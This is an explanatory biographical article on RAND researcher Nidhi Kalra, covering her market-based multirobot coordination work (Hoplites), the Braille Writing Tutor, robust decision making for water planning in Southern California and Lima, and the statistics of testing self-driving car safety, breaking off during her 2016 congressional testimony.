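# Nidhi Kalra: career and work, from robotics at Carnegie Mellon to decision science at RAND

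## The career in outline and the robotics doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

Nidhi Kalra trained as a roboticist and became a policy researcher at RAND, a US nonprofit that does research for governments and other clients. Much of her work there concerns decisions under deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

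Nidhi Kalra earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Cornell University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, according to her biographical page at RAND. Her thesis is dated December 2006. At RAND she led the organization's policy work on autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves in some or all conditions. In 2013 she helped the World Bank start its work in robust decision making, a RAND method that tests plans against many computer-generated futures. In 2018 she was senior technology policy adviser to Kamala D. Harris, then a US senator. By July 2026 she was a senior information scientist at RAND, a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy, and director of the Pardee Center, which has been RAND's center for methods like robust decision making since 2001.

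### The problem of tight coordination

Kalra's doctoral work dealt with teams of robots. Many team jobs can be divided into separate parts. If scientists want samples from twelve craters, for example, three robots can take four craters each and work independently. Other jobs require tight coordination, in which each robot's right action depends continuously on what its teammates are doing, so the work can't be divided this way.

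Her first example was sweeping a perimeter, which is useful in security and in mapping places that change. Suppose several robots patrol the edge of a site, spaced so that an intruder cannot slip between them, and one meets an obstacle and slows down. Its neighbours must then slow down too, close the gap, or turn back, and their choice changes the best move for the robots beyond them.

*Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Kalra, Zlot and colleagues, 2005), a survey of the field that Kalra co-wrote during her doctorate, explained why the usual solutions work poorly for such jobs. Robots carrying a beam have to move together and cannot split the job into separate tasks, so each robot's choices heavily constrain the others'. The job also needs several robots to succeed at once, so if one fails, the whole job usually fails.

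One remedy is to let a single computer plan for the whole team. In theory that planner can find the best plan, but the number of plans it must consider typically grows exponentially with team size. If each robot has five moves to choose from at every step, four robots have 5⁴ = 625 joint moves per step, and ten robots have about 9.8 million. The survey also lists practical drawbacks: the team stops if the central planner fails, the robots must keep sending it their data, and it responds slowly to local changes. Robots that rely only on local knowledge avoid these problems and react quickly, but choices that are good for each robot can add up to a poor result for the team.

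Market methods fall between these extremes. *A Free Market Architecture for Coordinating Multiple Robots*, an earlier work from the Robotics Institute, had proposed assigning revenues and costs to the possible plans for a job, dividing the job into parts, and letting the robots bid and negotiate for the parts. The survey illustrates the idea with robots on Mars that must visit a set of sites using as little energy as possible. Each site carries a maximum reward of $50 in virtual money, and each metre of travel costs $2. Each robot works out only its own costs, and the lowest bidder gets the contract. A robot 5 metres from a site bids $10 and so beats one 10 metres away, which bids $20. A robot for which the trip adds 25 metres or more should not take the job, because the travel would use up the whole reward.

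In the survey's notation, the auction looks for the allocation *A* that minimises a team cost such as

C(A) = Σ cᵣ(Tᵣ(A)),

where Tᵣ(A) is the set of tasks that *A* gives to robot or subteam *r*, and cᵣ is what those tasks cost it. Written this way, the problem assumes that the cost to one subteam does not depend on what its members or the other robots do elsewhere. For crater visits that is mostly harmless. In a perimeter sweep it fails at once: a robot cannot put a price on covering the north side without knowing where the robots to its east and west will be.

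In a richer format, the combinatorial auction, robots can bid on any bundle of tasks, so their bids can reflect that visiting two neighbouring sites together takes less effort than visiting them separately. But *n* tasks form 2ⁿ bundles, more than a million for twenty tasks, and the auction still settles only who does what, not how the winners should move relative to one another from second to second. According to the survey, most market systems of the time therefore used the auction to pick a subteam and left the movement to reactive rules, by which a robot responds to what it senses without planning ahead. Such rules take little computation and often suffice, but not for rovers that must stay in radio contact with a base station while they travel to distant sites, because these rovers have to plan their routes in advance around each other's positions. Kalra took up this harder case, in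 which tight coordination also needs long-range planning.

### How Hoplites works

Her system, Hoplites, shares its name with the ancient Greek infantry who fought in close formation. She built it with Anthony Stentz, who co-wrote all the papers in the series, and David Ferguson, who joined in 2004.

In a market approach to coordination, robots act as traders. Each tries to maximise its own profit, which the designers tie to progress on the team's job. Kalra and Stentz (2003), in *A Market Approach to Tightly-Coupled Multi-Robot Coordination*, tried this principle in its simplest form. Each robot repeatedly evaluated fine-grained actions and reacted to what its teammates were doing. The robots coordinated through this constant re-evaluation, without selling anything to each other.

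Passive coordination in Hoplites adds planning to this behaviour. Each robot works out its own most profitable plan, taking its teammates' behaviour as given, and keeps revising the plan as their behaviour changes. No robot tries to influence another directly. This needs little computation or communication, and it is enough in easy situations.

It can also get stuck. Suppose that robot A could earn 40 units by visiting a site behind a hill, at a travel cost of 10, but would lose radio contact unless robot B moved to the hilltop to relay its signal. B would lose 12 units by leaving its work elsewhere. Neither robot gains by changing its plan alone, so both keep their current plans, even though they would do better by changing together. Kalra's 2006 thesis, *A Market-Based Framework for Tightly-Coupled Planned Coordination in Multirobot Teams*, describes such traps as local minima.

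Active coordination solves this problem. A robot plans for itself and one or more teammates, then offers to buy their participation. In the invented example, A can pay B up to 30 units, and B will accept anything above 12. At a price of 20, A gains 10 units and B gains 8. The price only decides how they split the team's gain, which is 40 − 10 − 12 = 18 units. A deal is possible exactly when that gain is positive. So two self-interested robots will agree to a joint plan when it is good for the team, provided that their costs and rewards measure the team's interest correctly.

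In *Hoplites*, Kalra, Ferguson and Stentz (2005) explain that robots also use the market to vet candidate solutions and to choose between the two mechanisms according to the current demands of the task. A joint plan adds little when passive coordination is working well, but can be worth buying when it is working badly. The planning that takes the most computation then happens within small groups of robots that have made a deal. Two robots with five moves each have 25 joint moves to consider at each step, compared with 9.8 million for the full team of ten.

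IDM Lab's *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006 and AAMAS 2006* (2006) records a precedent for the pockets in TraderBots, the subject of M. Bernardine Dias's dissertation. In TraderBots, a robot that spots a better division of tasks within a subgroup can win the tasks from their holders, subcontract them to better-placed robots, and keep the difference. In Hoplites, robots instead trade a teammate's part in a joint plan, which Kalra's thesis counts as the first direct application of market methods to tight coordination.

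Dias and Robert Zlot were Kalra's other two regular collaborators at Carnegie Mellon. They wrote the survey with Kalra and Stentz, and a revised version appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* as *Market-based multirobot coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2006). The same four had already argued in *Market-Based Approaches for Coordination of Multi-Robot Teams at Different Granularities of Interaction* (Stentz, Dias and colleagues, 2004) that one market could split up a job, assign the parts and synchronise the robots while they carried them out. That paper drew on simulations and on real robots doing mapping, area reconnaissance and perimeter sweeping.

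### The experiments, 2003 to 2007

The 2003 paper on perimeter sweeping gave only preliminary results. In the technical report *Hoplites*, Kalra, Stentz and Ferguson (2004) compared the first version of the full system with existing coordination frameworks in a security sweep. Hoplites found significantly better solutions, and its advantage was largest in the most complex instances. That pattern would be expected if active coordination produced the advantage, since passive coordination has fewer chances to get stuck in simpler instances. The 2005 conference paper reported the same pattern against Hoplites' nearest competitors and added a trial on a team of mobile robots.

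The next test problem was harder. In *Constrained Exploration for Studies in Multirobot Coordination*, Kalra, Ferguson and Stentz (2006) formalised a domain in which robots explore while obeying a constraint that binds them together over long distances and periods. The survey's rovers, which must never lose contact with their base, face this kind of problem. The paper described three approaches to different aspects of it, all "intentional", meaning that the robots coordinate deliberately rather than relying on teamwork to emerge from simple rules.

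Kalra, Ferguson and Stentz (2007), in *A Generalized Framework for Solving Tightly-coupled Multirobot Planning Problems*, then extended Hoplites to give teammates more freedom in how they planned and coordinated. They tested it on constrained exploration, both in simulation and outdoors with a group of large autonomous vehicles. In simulation, it produced significantly better solutions than both a distributed method and a centralized one, and the required computation remained competitive with that of much simpler methods.

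Hoplites outperformed the centralized method, even though a central planner can in theory find the optimal plan. According to the thesis, Hoplites can often use planning algorithms that come with guarantees about the quality of their solutions where a centralized approach cannot. This is probably because such an algorithm may be practical for one robot or a small group but not for the joint plans of a whole team. A centralized planner then has to use a weaker algorithm and loses its theoretical advantage.

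These results are good, but they come from Hoplites' own builders, who chose problems that existing methods handled badly. They support using Hoplites for planned tight coordination but provide little evidence about other work. The survey acknowledges that market methods in general have limits. A market can be harder to build and give poorer solutions than a central planner when one is feasible, and it adds unnecessary design effort, communication and computation when simple local rules suffice.

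### Bad prices and the remedies

A robot market depends on its prices. Kalra and colleagues use the qualifier "well-designed" when they explain why selfish trading helps the team, and the survey shows how much good design involves. The designer has to give each robot a cost or utility function that it can evaluate without complete knowledge of the team, and then define how the robots' individual values relate to the team's objective. If a bid combines several things, such as the quality of the work and the energy spent on it, the designer also has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

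Even with the right functions, the robots may put the wrong numbers into them. A robot estimates the effort of driving to a site from its map, which may be incomplete or out of date. When it has several sites to visit, estimating the effort for even one can require solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points, for which no known method is fast in every case. Robots use approximations instead, so their bids are often somewhat inaccurate, and the auction then gives tasks to robots that are not the best placed to do them.

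The same error can be worse for joint plans. In the example of the two robots and the hill, suppose B's map omits a ravine, so moving to the hilltop actually costs B 35 units instead of 12. Both robots still accept the deal at a price of 20, and the team ends up 5 units worse off than if they had never traded. The market can't detect the error until B reaches the ravine.

Theoretical guarantees do not help here. According to the survey, Lagoudakis and colleagues proved that in one common type of auction, where each robot bids the cost a task would add to its route, the team's total cost is never more than twice the optimum. But such results, as the survey presents them, assume that the robots' cost estimates are accurate.

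The survey's main answer is for robots to keep trading tasks. A robot that learns more about the terrain can auction its tasks again, and in some systems any robot can hold an auction at any time, so a bad early allocation is corrected as the map improves. This also removes some of the drawback of approximate solutions, since time spent computing a perfect plan is largely wasted if new information is going to overturn it. The survey also cites early work on learning better cost estimates. Hoplites takes the same approach, and in the thesis its robots replan frequently and improve their solutions as information comes in.

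It is a reasonable answer for tasks that one robot can hand over to another, but a weaker one for tightly coordinated teams, where one robot's change of plan can spoil all the others' plans. According to the survey, "significant work remains in replanning" for such teams.

Talebpour, Savarè and Martinoli ran into this difficulty ten years on, in *Market-based Coordination in Dynamic Environments Based on Hoplites Framework* (2017), when they applied Hoplites to problems for which Kalra had not built it. Working at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, they used it for assigning tasks in space and for persistent coverage, in which robots must keep returning to every part of an area. They had to modify the replanning, which the survey had marked as unfinished, to stop the robots from producing inefficient or invalid plans. To do this, they gave the robots priorities and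 made them take turns. They also based the coordination on a maximum plan length instead of time. With these changes, the method generally solved both problems in realistic simulations, which closely followed the results on real robots. For persistent coverage, they recommend it only where a moderately fine division of the area is enough, as in patrolling.

### The Braille Writing Tutor

While working on her thesis, Kalra also worked on the Braille Writing Tutor, a device that teaches blind children to write. Carnegie Mellon University's *A Braille-Teaching Tool*, a news page from fall 2006, names her as the primary researcher on the project. The project belonged to TechBridgeWorld, a Carnegie Mellon group founded by Dias that develops technology with and for developing communities.

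Children usually write Braille by hand with a slate and stylus, punching dots into the back of the paper so that raised letters appear on the front. They have to write from right to left and form every letter as its mirror image, and they can't check the result until they finish the page and turn it over. In *A Braille Writing Tutor to Combat Illiteracy in Developing Communities*, Kalra, Lauwers and Dias (2007) count these difficulties and a shortage of trained teachers among the reasons fewer than 3% of the 145 million blind people in developing countries could read and write.

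The tutor is meant to reduce the delay. An electronic slate registers what the child writes with the stylus and sends it to a computer, which immediately speaks the letter aloud and tells the child whether it is correct. The requirements came from long conversations with the Mathru School for the Blind in Bangalore, India, which needed a robust, cheap device that used little power. Kalra took the tutor there for a six-week field study. Tom Lauwers, a fellow doctoral student who worked on it with her, said afterwards that it had made writing easier and more interesting for the children at every level.

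*Iterative Design of A Braille Writing Tutor to Combat Illiteracy* (Kalra, Lauwers and colleagues, 2007) describes several rounds of design with the school. Daniel Dewey and Thomas Stepleton had joined as co-authors by then. Two undergraduates, Kaleem Rahman and Saurabh Sanghvi, continued the work in the summer of 2008. They spent ten weeks in Bangalore testing and improving the tutor and wrote two new games for it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Braille Writing Tutor*. When Robohub, a robotics news site, interviewed Dias about TechBridgeWorld in 2015, the conversation still centred on a device that helps blind people learn to write.

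## Methods for deciding under deep uncertainty at RAND and the World Bank

After her doctorate, Kalra moved into policy research. Neither her current RAND biography nor an older one on the World Bank's blog site gives the year she joined RAND, her first post there or her reason for leaving robotics. She was working on decision methods by 2011, when she and RAND researcher Robert Lempert published *Managing Climate Risks in Developing Countries with Robust Decision Making*.

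Lempert had originated robust decision making (RDM) at RAND with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. RDM belongs to decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), a family of methods for choosing policies without relying on one agreed forecast. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) used RDM to ask which near-term policies would serve both the economy and the environment through the 21st century. In their simulation, pollution rose with population and wealth and fell with new technology. They tested a pollution-trading policy in many computer-generated futures, including some with abrupt changes in technology or in what people value. They then identified the groups of futures in which the policy did badly and used them to improve it.

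### How an RDM study works

Kalra co-wrote a later summary, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013). Analysts usually make a best-estimate forecast and then look for the plan that suits it. That works well when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. In RDM, analysts work in the reverse order, starting with a plan and searching for futures in which it would fail. The computer model only has to calculate what follows from a given set of assumptions, so nobody needs to treat any single run as a forecast.

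The summary's main example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water provider in Southern California. In 2005, without considering climate change, the agency drew up a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. RAND's analysts helped the agency re-examine the plan in 2007.

Such a study begins with framing, in which decision makers and analysts together list the possible actions, the uncertainties outside the decision makers' control, the measures of success, and the models that connect these things. Here the agency counted its plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

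The analysts then ran the plan through 200 futures, each with its own assumptions about the climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and social and economic conditions. The plan failed in about 120 of them. The analysts had chosen the 200 futures to cover the possibilities and had not weighted them by likelihood, so this does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

Next they looked for what the failures had in common, a step known as scenario discovery. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. The plan would be expensive if rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the share of that water reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise, the plan should do reasonably well.

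The last steps are to compare trade-offs and revise the plan. The analysts tested versions in which the agency checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted to correct it if the gap passed a set threshold. Adding these reviews to the original plan cut failures from about 120 to about 30. Adding further measures immediately removed more failures but made the plan harder to carry out. The agency settled on regular reviews plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. Most of the improvement came from the reviews, and achieving it depends on a real agency acting as promptly as the simulated one.

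If the revised plan still has serious weaknesses, the analysts repeat the cycle. They are looking for a robust plan, which does acceptably well across many futures but need not be the best for any particular one.

### Regret, with an invented example

One way to compare plans is by regret, the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would achieve in that future. The scores below are invented. Higher scores are better, and regrets are in brackets.

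| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Average score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 11 (0) | 9 (0) | 1 (5) | 7 | 5 |
| Plan B | 7 (4) | 7 (2) | 6 (0) | 6.67 | 4 |

If the three futures get equal weight, A has the better average. But in the third future A scores 1 point and B scores 6, so choosing A would mean a regret of 5. The regret from choosing B is never more than 4, which makes B the better choice for someone who wants to keep the largest possible regret small.

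Analysts using RDM can ask what someone would have to believe to prefer B, rather than impose one rule for choosing. Suppose the third future has probability *p* and the other two are equally likely. Then A's expected score is 10 − 9*p* and B's is 7 − *p*, so B's is higher only when *p* is above 3/8. On this measure, someone who puts the chance of the third future at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% should both choose A. If they also agree that any score below 5 would be a disaster, they have a reason to choose B or to look for a way to improve A's score in the third future.

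### The World Bank year

In 2013 Kalra worked at the World Bank as a senior decision scientist in the office of the chief economist for sustainable development. The Bank finances roads, dams and power plants that have to be useful for decades, so its economists regularly have to judge projects against futures they can't predict. Kalra and Laura Bonzanigo, a colleague in that office, wrote *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World*, a practical introduction to newer methods for making such judgments. According to the World Bank, they began by reviewing the economic analysis of ten Bank projects approved between 2002 and 2011 to see how lending projects dealt with deep uncertainty.

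*Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (2014) is the most general statement of the approach from this period. Kalra was its lead author, and her co-authors included Lempert and Stéphane Hallegatte of the Bank's climate change group. The paper divides decision processes into two kinds. In an "agree-on-assumptions" process, the parties first settle what the future will look like and then calculate which option is best. In an "agree-on-decisions" process, analysts first test the options under everyone's assumptions, and the parties then try to agree on what to do.

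The argument for testing the options first is partly political. People know that the assumptions will decide which project is chosen, so they press for assumptions that favour the project they already want. Many assumptions are also buried in the models, where decision makers can't easily inspect them. Testing the options first lets people keep their different views of the future and find out whether those views affect the choice.

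A proposed flood defence for New Orleans illustrates how much the assumptions can matter. Building and running a system to withstand category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, would cost an estimated $20 billion. The expected benefit is the damage it would prevent,

B = Σ pₙdₙ / (1 + δ)ⁿ,

where pₙ is the chance of such a hurricane hitting the city in year *n*, dₙ is the loss it would cause, and δ is the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. The authors start with a chance of 1 in 500 per year and a loss of about $25 billion. They get a benefit of $1.3 billion at a discount rate of 7% and $6 billion at 3%. (These totals fit a loss that grows by about 3% a year, the rate the paper uses for economic growth.) On either figure the city should not build.

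But if climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely over the century, the benefit at the 3% rate rises to $23 billion, which exceeds the project's $20 billion cost. If the true loss is $60 billion, which the paper describes as conservative, the benefit at 3% is $46 billion. Side effects, such as new businesses attracted by the protection or more people living in harm's way, could double or halve the result. The plausible range then runs from $0.6 billion to $92 billion.

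Governments can still use cost-benefit analysis under the approach that Kalra and her colleagues propose, but analysts calculate costs and benefits for many sets of assumptions before anyone has to choose between them. Separating the measure from the process in this way is sensible, and it makes the proposal less radical than the contrast between the two kinds of process suggests. A city still has to make the hard judgement of how much to pay for protection when a defence pays for itself in some futures and wastes most of its cost in others.

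### Lima's long-term water plan

Kalra tested these ideas most fully in a study of Lima's water supply that she conducted with David Groves and others for the World Bank. In his slides, Groves identifies himself as director of RAND's Water and Climate Resilience Center and describes the project as joint work with the Bank and Lima's water utility, SEDAPAL. The study's title page instead lists Kalra and Groves under a company called Evolving Logic.

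Lima gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year and had nearly ten million inhabitants at the time. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a Master Plan of twelve projects, including reservoirs, treatment plants, tunnels and desalination plants, to be finished by 2040 at a cost of $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for another $400 million. SEDAPAL had based the plan on recent demand trends and the historical climate. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) asked whether the fourteen projects would be enough, whether the city needed all of them, and which should come first.

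SEDAPAL defined success as meeting at least 90% of demand at least 90% of the time, measured monthly. The team then varied demand, river flows and whether three of the projects could be built. Annual demand in 2040 ranged from 730 to 1,790 million cubic metres, compared with 855 million at the time of the study. Changes in river flows ranged from a 60% fall to a 90% rise. The three projects might prove impossible to build because SEDAPAL lacked full authority over two of them and the third would bring water from the Amazon region through a controversial tunnel. The team combined demand and river flow into 300 futures and considered each with and without the three projects, which made 600 cases.

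The existing system only just met the target, at 90.4%. Without new projects, it would fail in every future where demand exceeded about 920 million cubic metres, well below the 1,125 million that SEDAPAL expected for 2040. Building all the projects made the system reliable in many more futures, including some with demand above the forecast, but not in those where river flows fell sharply or demand rose much further.

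The full set was also wasteful. Fourteen projects can form more than 16,000 combinations, too many to test fully when each run of the water model took five minutes. The team therefore used a simpler calculation to find promising combinations and ran only those through the full model. Ten projects costing $1.83 billion met the target in every future in which the full set did, for about a quarter less money. One of the four rejected projects, the Autisha reservoir with its treatment plant, could reduce the city's supply in dry futures because it took water from the same river as a more effective plant.

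Without two of the difficult projects, a transfer from the Cañete river and a treatment plant at Chosica with an enlarged tunnel, the city could generally meet the target only if demand stayed below SEDAPAL's forecast. Adding the remaining projects to a set of six that cost $1.24 billion allowed the city to meet the target in only one more of the 300 futures.

The team turned these results into a decision tree. It recommended that SEDAPAL start at once on three projects, costing $794 million, that appeared in all the best combinations. SEDAPAL should then try to remove the obstacles to the Cañete and Chosica projects and choose the next group based on whether it succeeded. Later investments would depend on how demand and river flow developed. If both developed unfavorably, the utility would have to save water or find other sources, since no combination of the fourteen projects would be enough.

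Kalra and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the first three projects "no-regret", meaning useful whatever the future brings. If demand stayed at its old level and the rivers kept their historical flow, the existing system would still meet the target and the city could have saved the money. That future is unlikely because Lima is growing quickly, but judging it unlikely requires some of the prediction that the method is supposed to avoid. One project, the Pomacocha reservoir with the Huachipa treatment plant, accounts for most of the cost, at $767 million.

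In 2015, the team said the study had helped SEDAPAL realise that it could save over $600 million, postpone less urgent projects, win support from regulators and pay more attention to managing demand. It was then too early to know what Lima would build over the following decades. *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), which the World Bank published, followed up the study by applying DMDU methods to SEDAPAL's drought plan. It examined shorter emergencies and considered other kinds of response, whereas the earlier study had dealt only with long-term trends and projects to increase supply.

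### The choice of futures, plans and measures

A critic can object that an RDM study only finds weaknesses within the futures, plans and measures that someone has put into it. In the invented example, A beats B in every future if the third is left out. With all three futures included, adding a plan C that scores 13, 0 and 0 raises the best available score in the first future from 11 to 13. Nobody would sensibly choose C, but adding it raises B's largest regret from 4 to 6 while A's stays at 5, which makes A look safer than B.

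The Lima team acknowledged that 300 futures was an arbitrary number and that 250 or 500 might have worked just as well. Because nobody had produced detailed flow projections for Lima's rivers, they based the range of possible flows on the most extreme rainfall changes in a set of climate models. They left out efficiency and demand management because SEDAPAL was exploring those options separately and wanted the study to concentrate on its Master Plan.

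The team also measured success for the city as a whole. When all the projects are feasible, the best six-project combination can meet the target under SEDAPAL's expected demand and historical river flows, but it brings no additional water to Northern Lima and Callao. That area accounts for only 7% of demand, so a shortage there has little effect on a city-wide figure. The team reported the regional shortfall, but a separate target for each district could have led to a different recommendation.

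Practitioners reasonably argue that the futures only need to cover the range closely enough to show where a plan begins to fail, and that analysts can run more cases wherever that boundary is unclear. To choose inputs, they rely on the people who have to use the results. SEDAPAL's engineers belonged to the Lima team and spoke with the other members every week, sometimes every day. After presenting early results in April 2014, the team changed the scope of the analysis in response to comments from managers and others.

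They can also point out that ordinary forecasts depend on the same kinds of choice, often less visibly. Lempert and colleagues cite a US law, up for renewal in 2007, under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewing it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied that payment from zero to full compensation, along with sixteen other factors, and found that almost any payment above zero reversed the conclusion.

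A wide search can expose an assumption hidden in a single forecast, but it can't supply an option that nobody has thought of or allowed into the study. In Lima, extra runs could not have shown whether repairing leaks was cheaper than building a reservoir, because none of the runs included repairs. Kalra and colleagues recommended a further study to compare such measures with the construction projects.

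### The RAND center and the professional society

Around the time of the Lima study, Kalra also led RAND's Center for Decision Making Under Uncertainty. The older biography and Groves's slides list her as director, while RAND's current biography lists her as codirector. She may have led the center alone at first and shared the post later, but neither biography gives dates. In a 2016 TEDx talk, *What if? The key to making good decisions*, she encouraged a general audience to prepare for several possible futures instead of trying to guess what will happen.

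Kalra has also been vice president of the Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty, whose founding members included the World Bank. RAND gives no dates for this post either. The society announced Lempert as president and Jan Kwakkel as vice president for 2019–2020 (Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty, 2018), so Kalra did not serve in that term. By August 2026 the president was Edmundo Molina-Perez, another member of the Lima team, and the vice president was Julie Rozenberg of the World Bank.

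## How safe is a self-driving car: the research and the testimony to Congress

At RAND, Kalra returned to robots as a policy researcher. She, lead author James Anderson and four others published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, a guide for policymakers, in 2014 and again in 2016. Kalra later cited the guide for both the technology's benefits and its risks. A computer can't be drunk, distracted or tired, but hackers could cause a crash, and cheaper, easier travel could put more cars on the road. Officials also needed to know how safe the vehicles were, but nobody had a good way to find out.

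### How many miles of driving would be enough

The obvious way to measure the safety of self-driving cars was to drive them and count the crashes. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two involving injuries and none involving a death. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared this record with human driving but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths, because the fleet had driven too little. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Susan Paddock, a senior statistician at RAND, calculated how much driving would be enough.

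Their benchmark was human driving in the United States in 2013, when crashes killed 32,719 people. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the failure rates per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. At those rates, human drivers covering Google's 1.3 million miles would have injured about one person.

The easiest case is a fleet that never fails. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *Rⁿ*. When that chance is small, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than the one assumed. For a confidence level *C*, the required number of miles is

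n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For the human death rate, *R* is 1 − 0.0000000109. With *C* at 95%, the top of the fraction is about −3.0 and the bottom about −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

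A real fleet will have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to estimate its failure rate. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures, and knowing the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 of them. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died.

Their last calculation is closest to what a regulator wants to know, which is whether the cars are safer than people. Here two kinds of error matter. The confidence level limits the chance of declaring a vehicle safer when it is not, and power is the chance of detecting that it is safer when it is. If *H* is the human failure rate and *λ* the rate expected of the cars, the required distance is

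n = λ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ)]²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. For cars with a death rate 20% below the human one, *λ* is 0.872 per 100 million miles and *n* comes to 11.3 billion. Without z₂ the answer drops to 5 billion, but then a fleet that really is 20% safer has only an even chance of passing the test.

Kalra and Paddock give these results for all three measures, with the driving time for the 100-car fleet:

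| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A failure rate no higher than the human one, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The failure rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A failure rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

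The failure rate of safer cars is harder to measure because there are fewer failures to count. A fleet with half the human death rate has to drive twice as far, 17.6 billion miles, before the 96 deaths occur. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is also hardest when their death rates are nearly equal. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars.

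Even these figures are optimistic. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known constant, but it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and could keep falling as ordinary cars improve. People also fail to report many injuries and crashes, so the human rates for those are uncertain.

Days after the report came out, Peter Bishop of the British safety consultancy Adelard replied on a mailing list that testers might do better to count crashes rather than deaths. In Bishop (2016), *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, he pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated from the report's graph that the test would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. This is a fair point about practicality, and the report's own mileages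 for crashes are far lower than those for deaths. But the million miles have to be free of crashes, and Google's fleet had already had several. The argument also assumes that a computer's crashes are about as severe as a person's. A system that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian would do well on a count of crashes.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding other tests, including simulation, mathematical modelling and trials of specific scenarios. They also proposed pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability. Because some uncertainty would still remain, they wanted regulators to plan from the start to collect evidence, review it on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly. The Southern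 California water plan includes regular reviews for the same reason.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, now publishes crash data from its driverless cars. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), the company claims 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and zero fatalities, based on self-reported data.

The more miles a fleet has driven, the more its safety record can prove. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

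That distance is well past the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in reported injuries. Detecting an 82% improvement would take only about 8 million miles at the 2013 injury rate. (This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula above uses an approximation that breaks down when failures are very few.) Chance would therefore be a poor explanation for the result. Errors in the comparison would be a more serious worry, since driving more miles would not correct them.

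The same distance is short for comparing death rates. At the 2013 human rate, there would be 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. Even if the fleet had killed nobody, the confidence that its death rate is below the 2013 human rate would be 94.7%, just under the usual 95%.

The 11 billion miles in the 2016 study, though, are the target for cars that are only 20% safer than human drivers. If such a fleet's death rate were also 82% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was lower.

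Kalra and Paddock were also considering cars that could drive anywhere a person can, while Waymo operates in a limited set of places. They used the national death rate for all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. For Waymo, the fairer comparison is with human drivers in similar conditions. According to the 2016 study, the same formulas work for partial automation with a different human rate. But a good result in Waymo's areas is weak evidence of how the cars would do on a rural road in snow. And if human drivers in those areas have a lower death rate than the national one, these estimates of the miles the company needs are too low.

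Waymo collected this evidence while carrying passengers, so its record does not contradict the claim that test fleets can't prove safety before a public launch. The record fits what Kalra told Congress at the time, that people could quickly learn how safe the cars were once they were in wide use.

### Three hearings

Kalra testified three times in about six months. She first appeared on 16 November 2016, before the Senate Appropriations subcommittee that funds transportation and housing. In the transcript, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution* (2016), she uses the figure of 5 billion miles for a fleet with a 20% lower death rate. That figure understated the problem because it gives the test only an even chance of success. She then pointed out that Americans drive 8 billion miles every day. If autonomous vehicles did 1% of that driving, they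 would cover the 11 billion miles of the stricter test in about five months.

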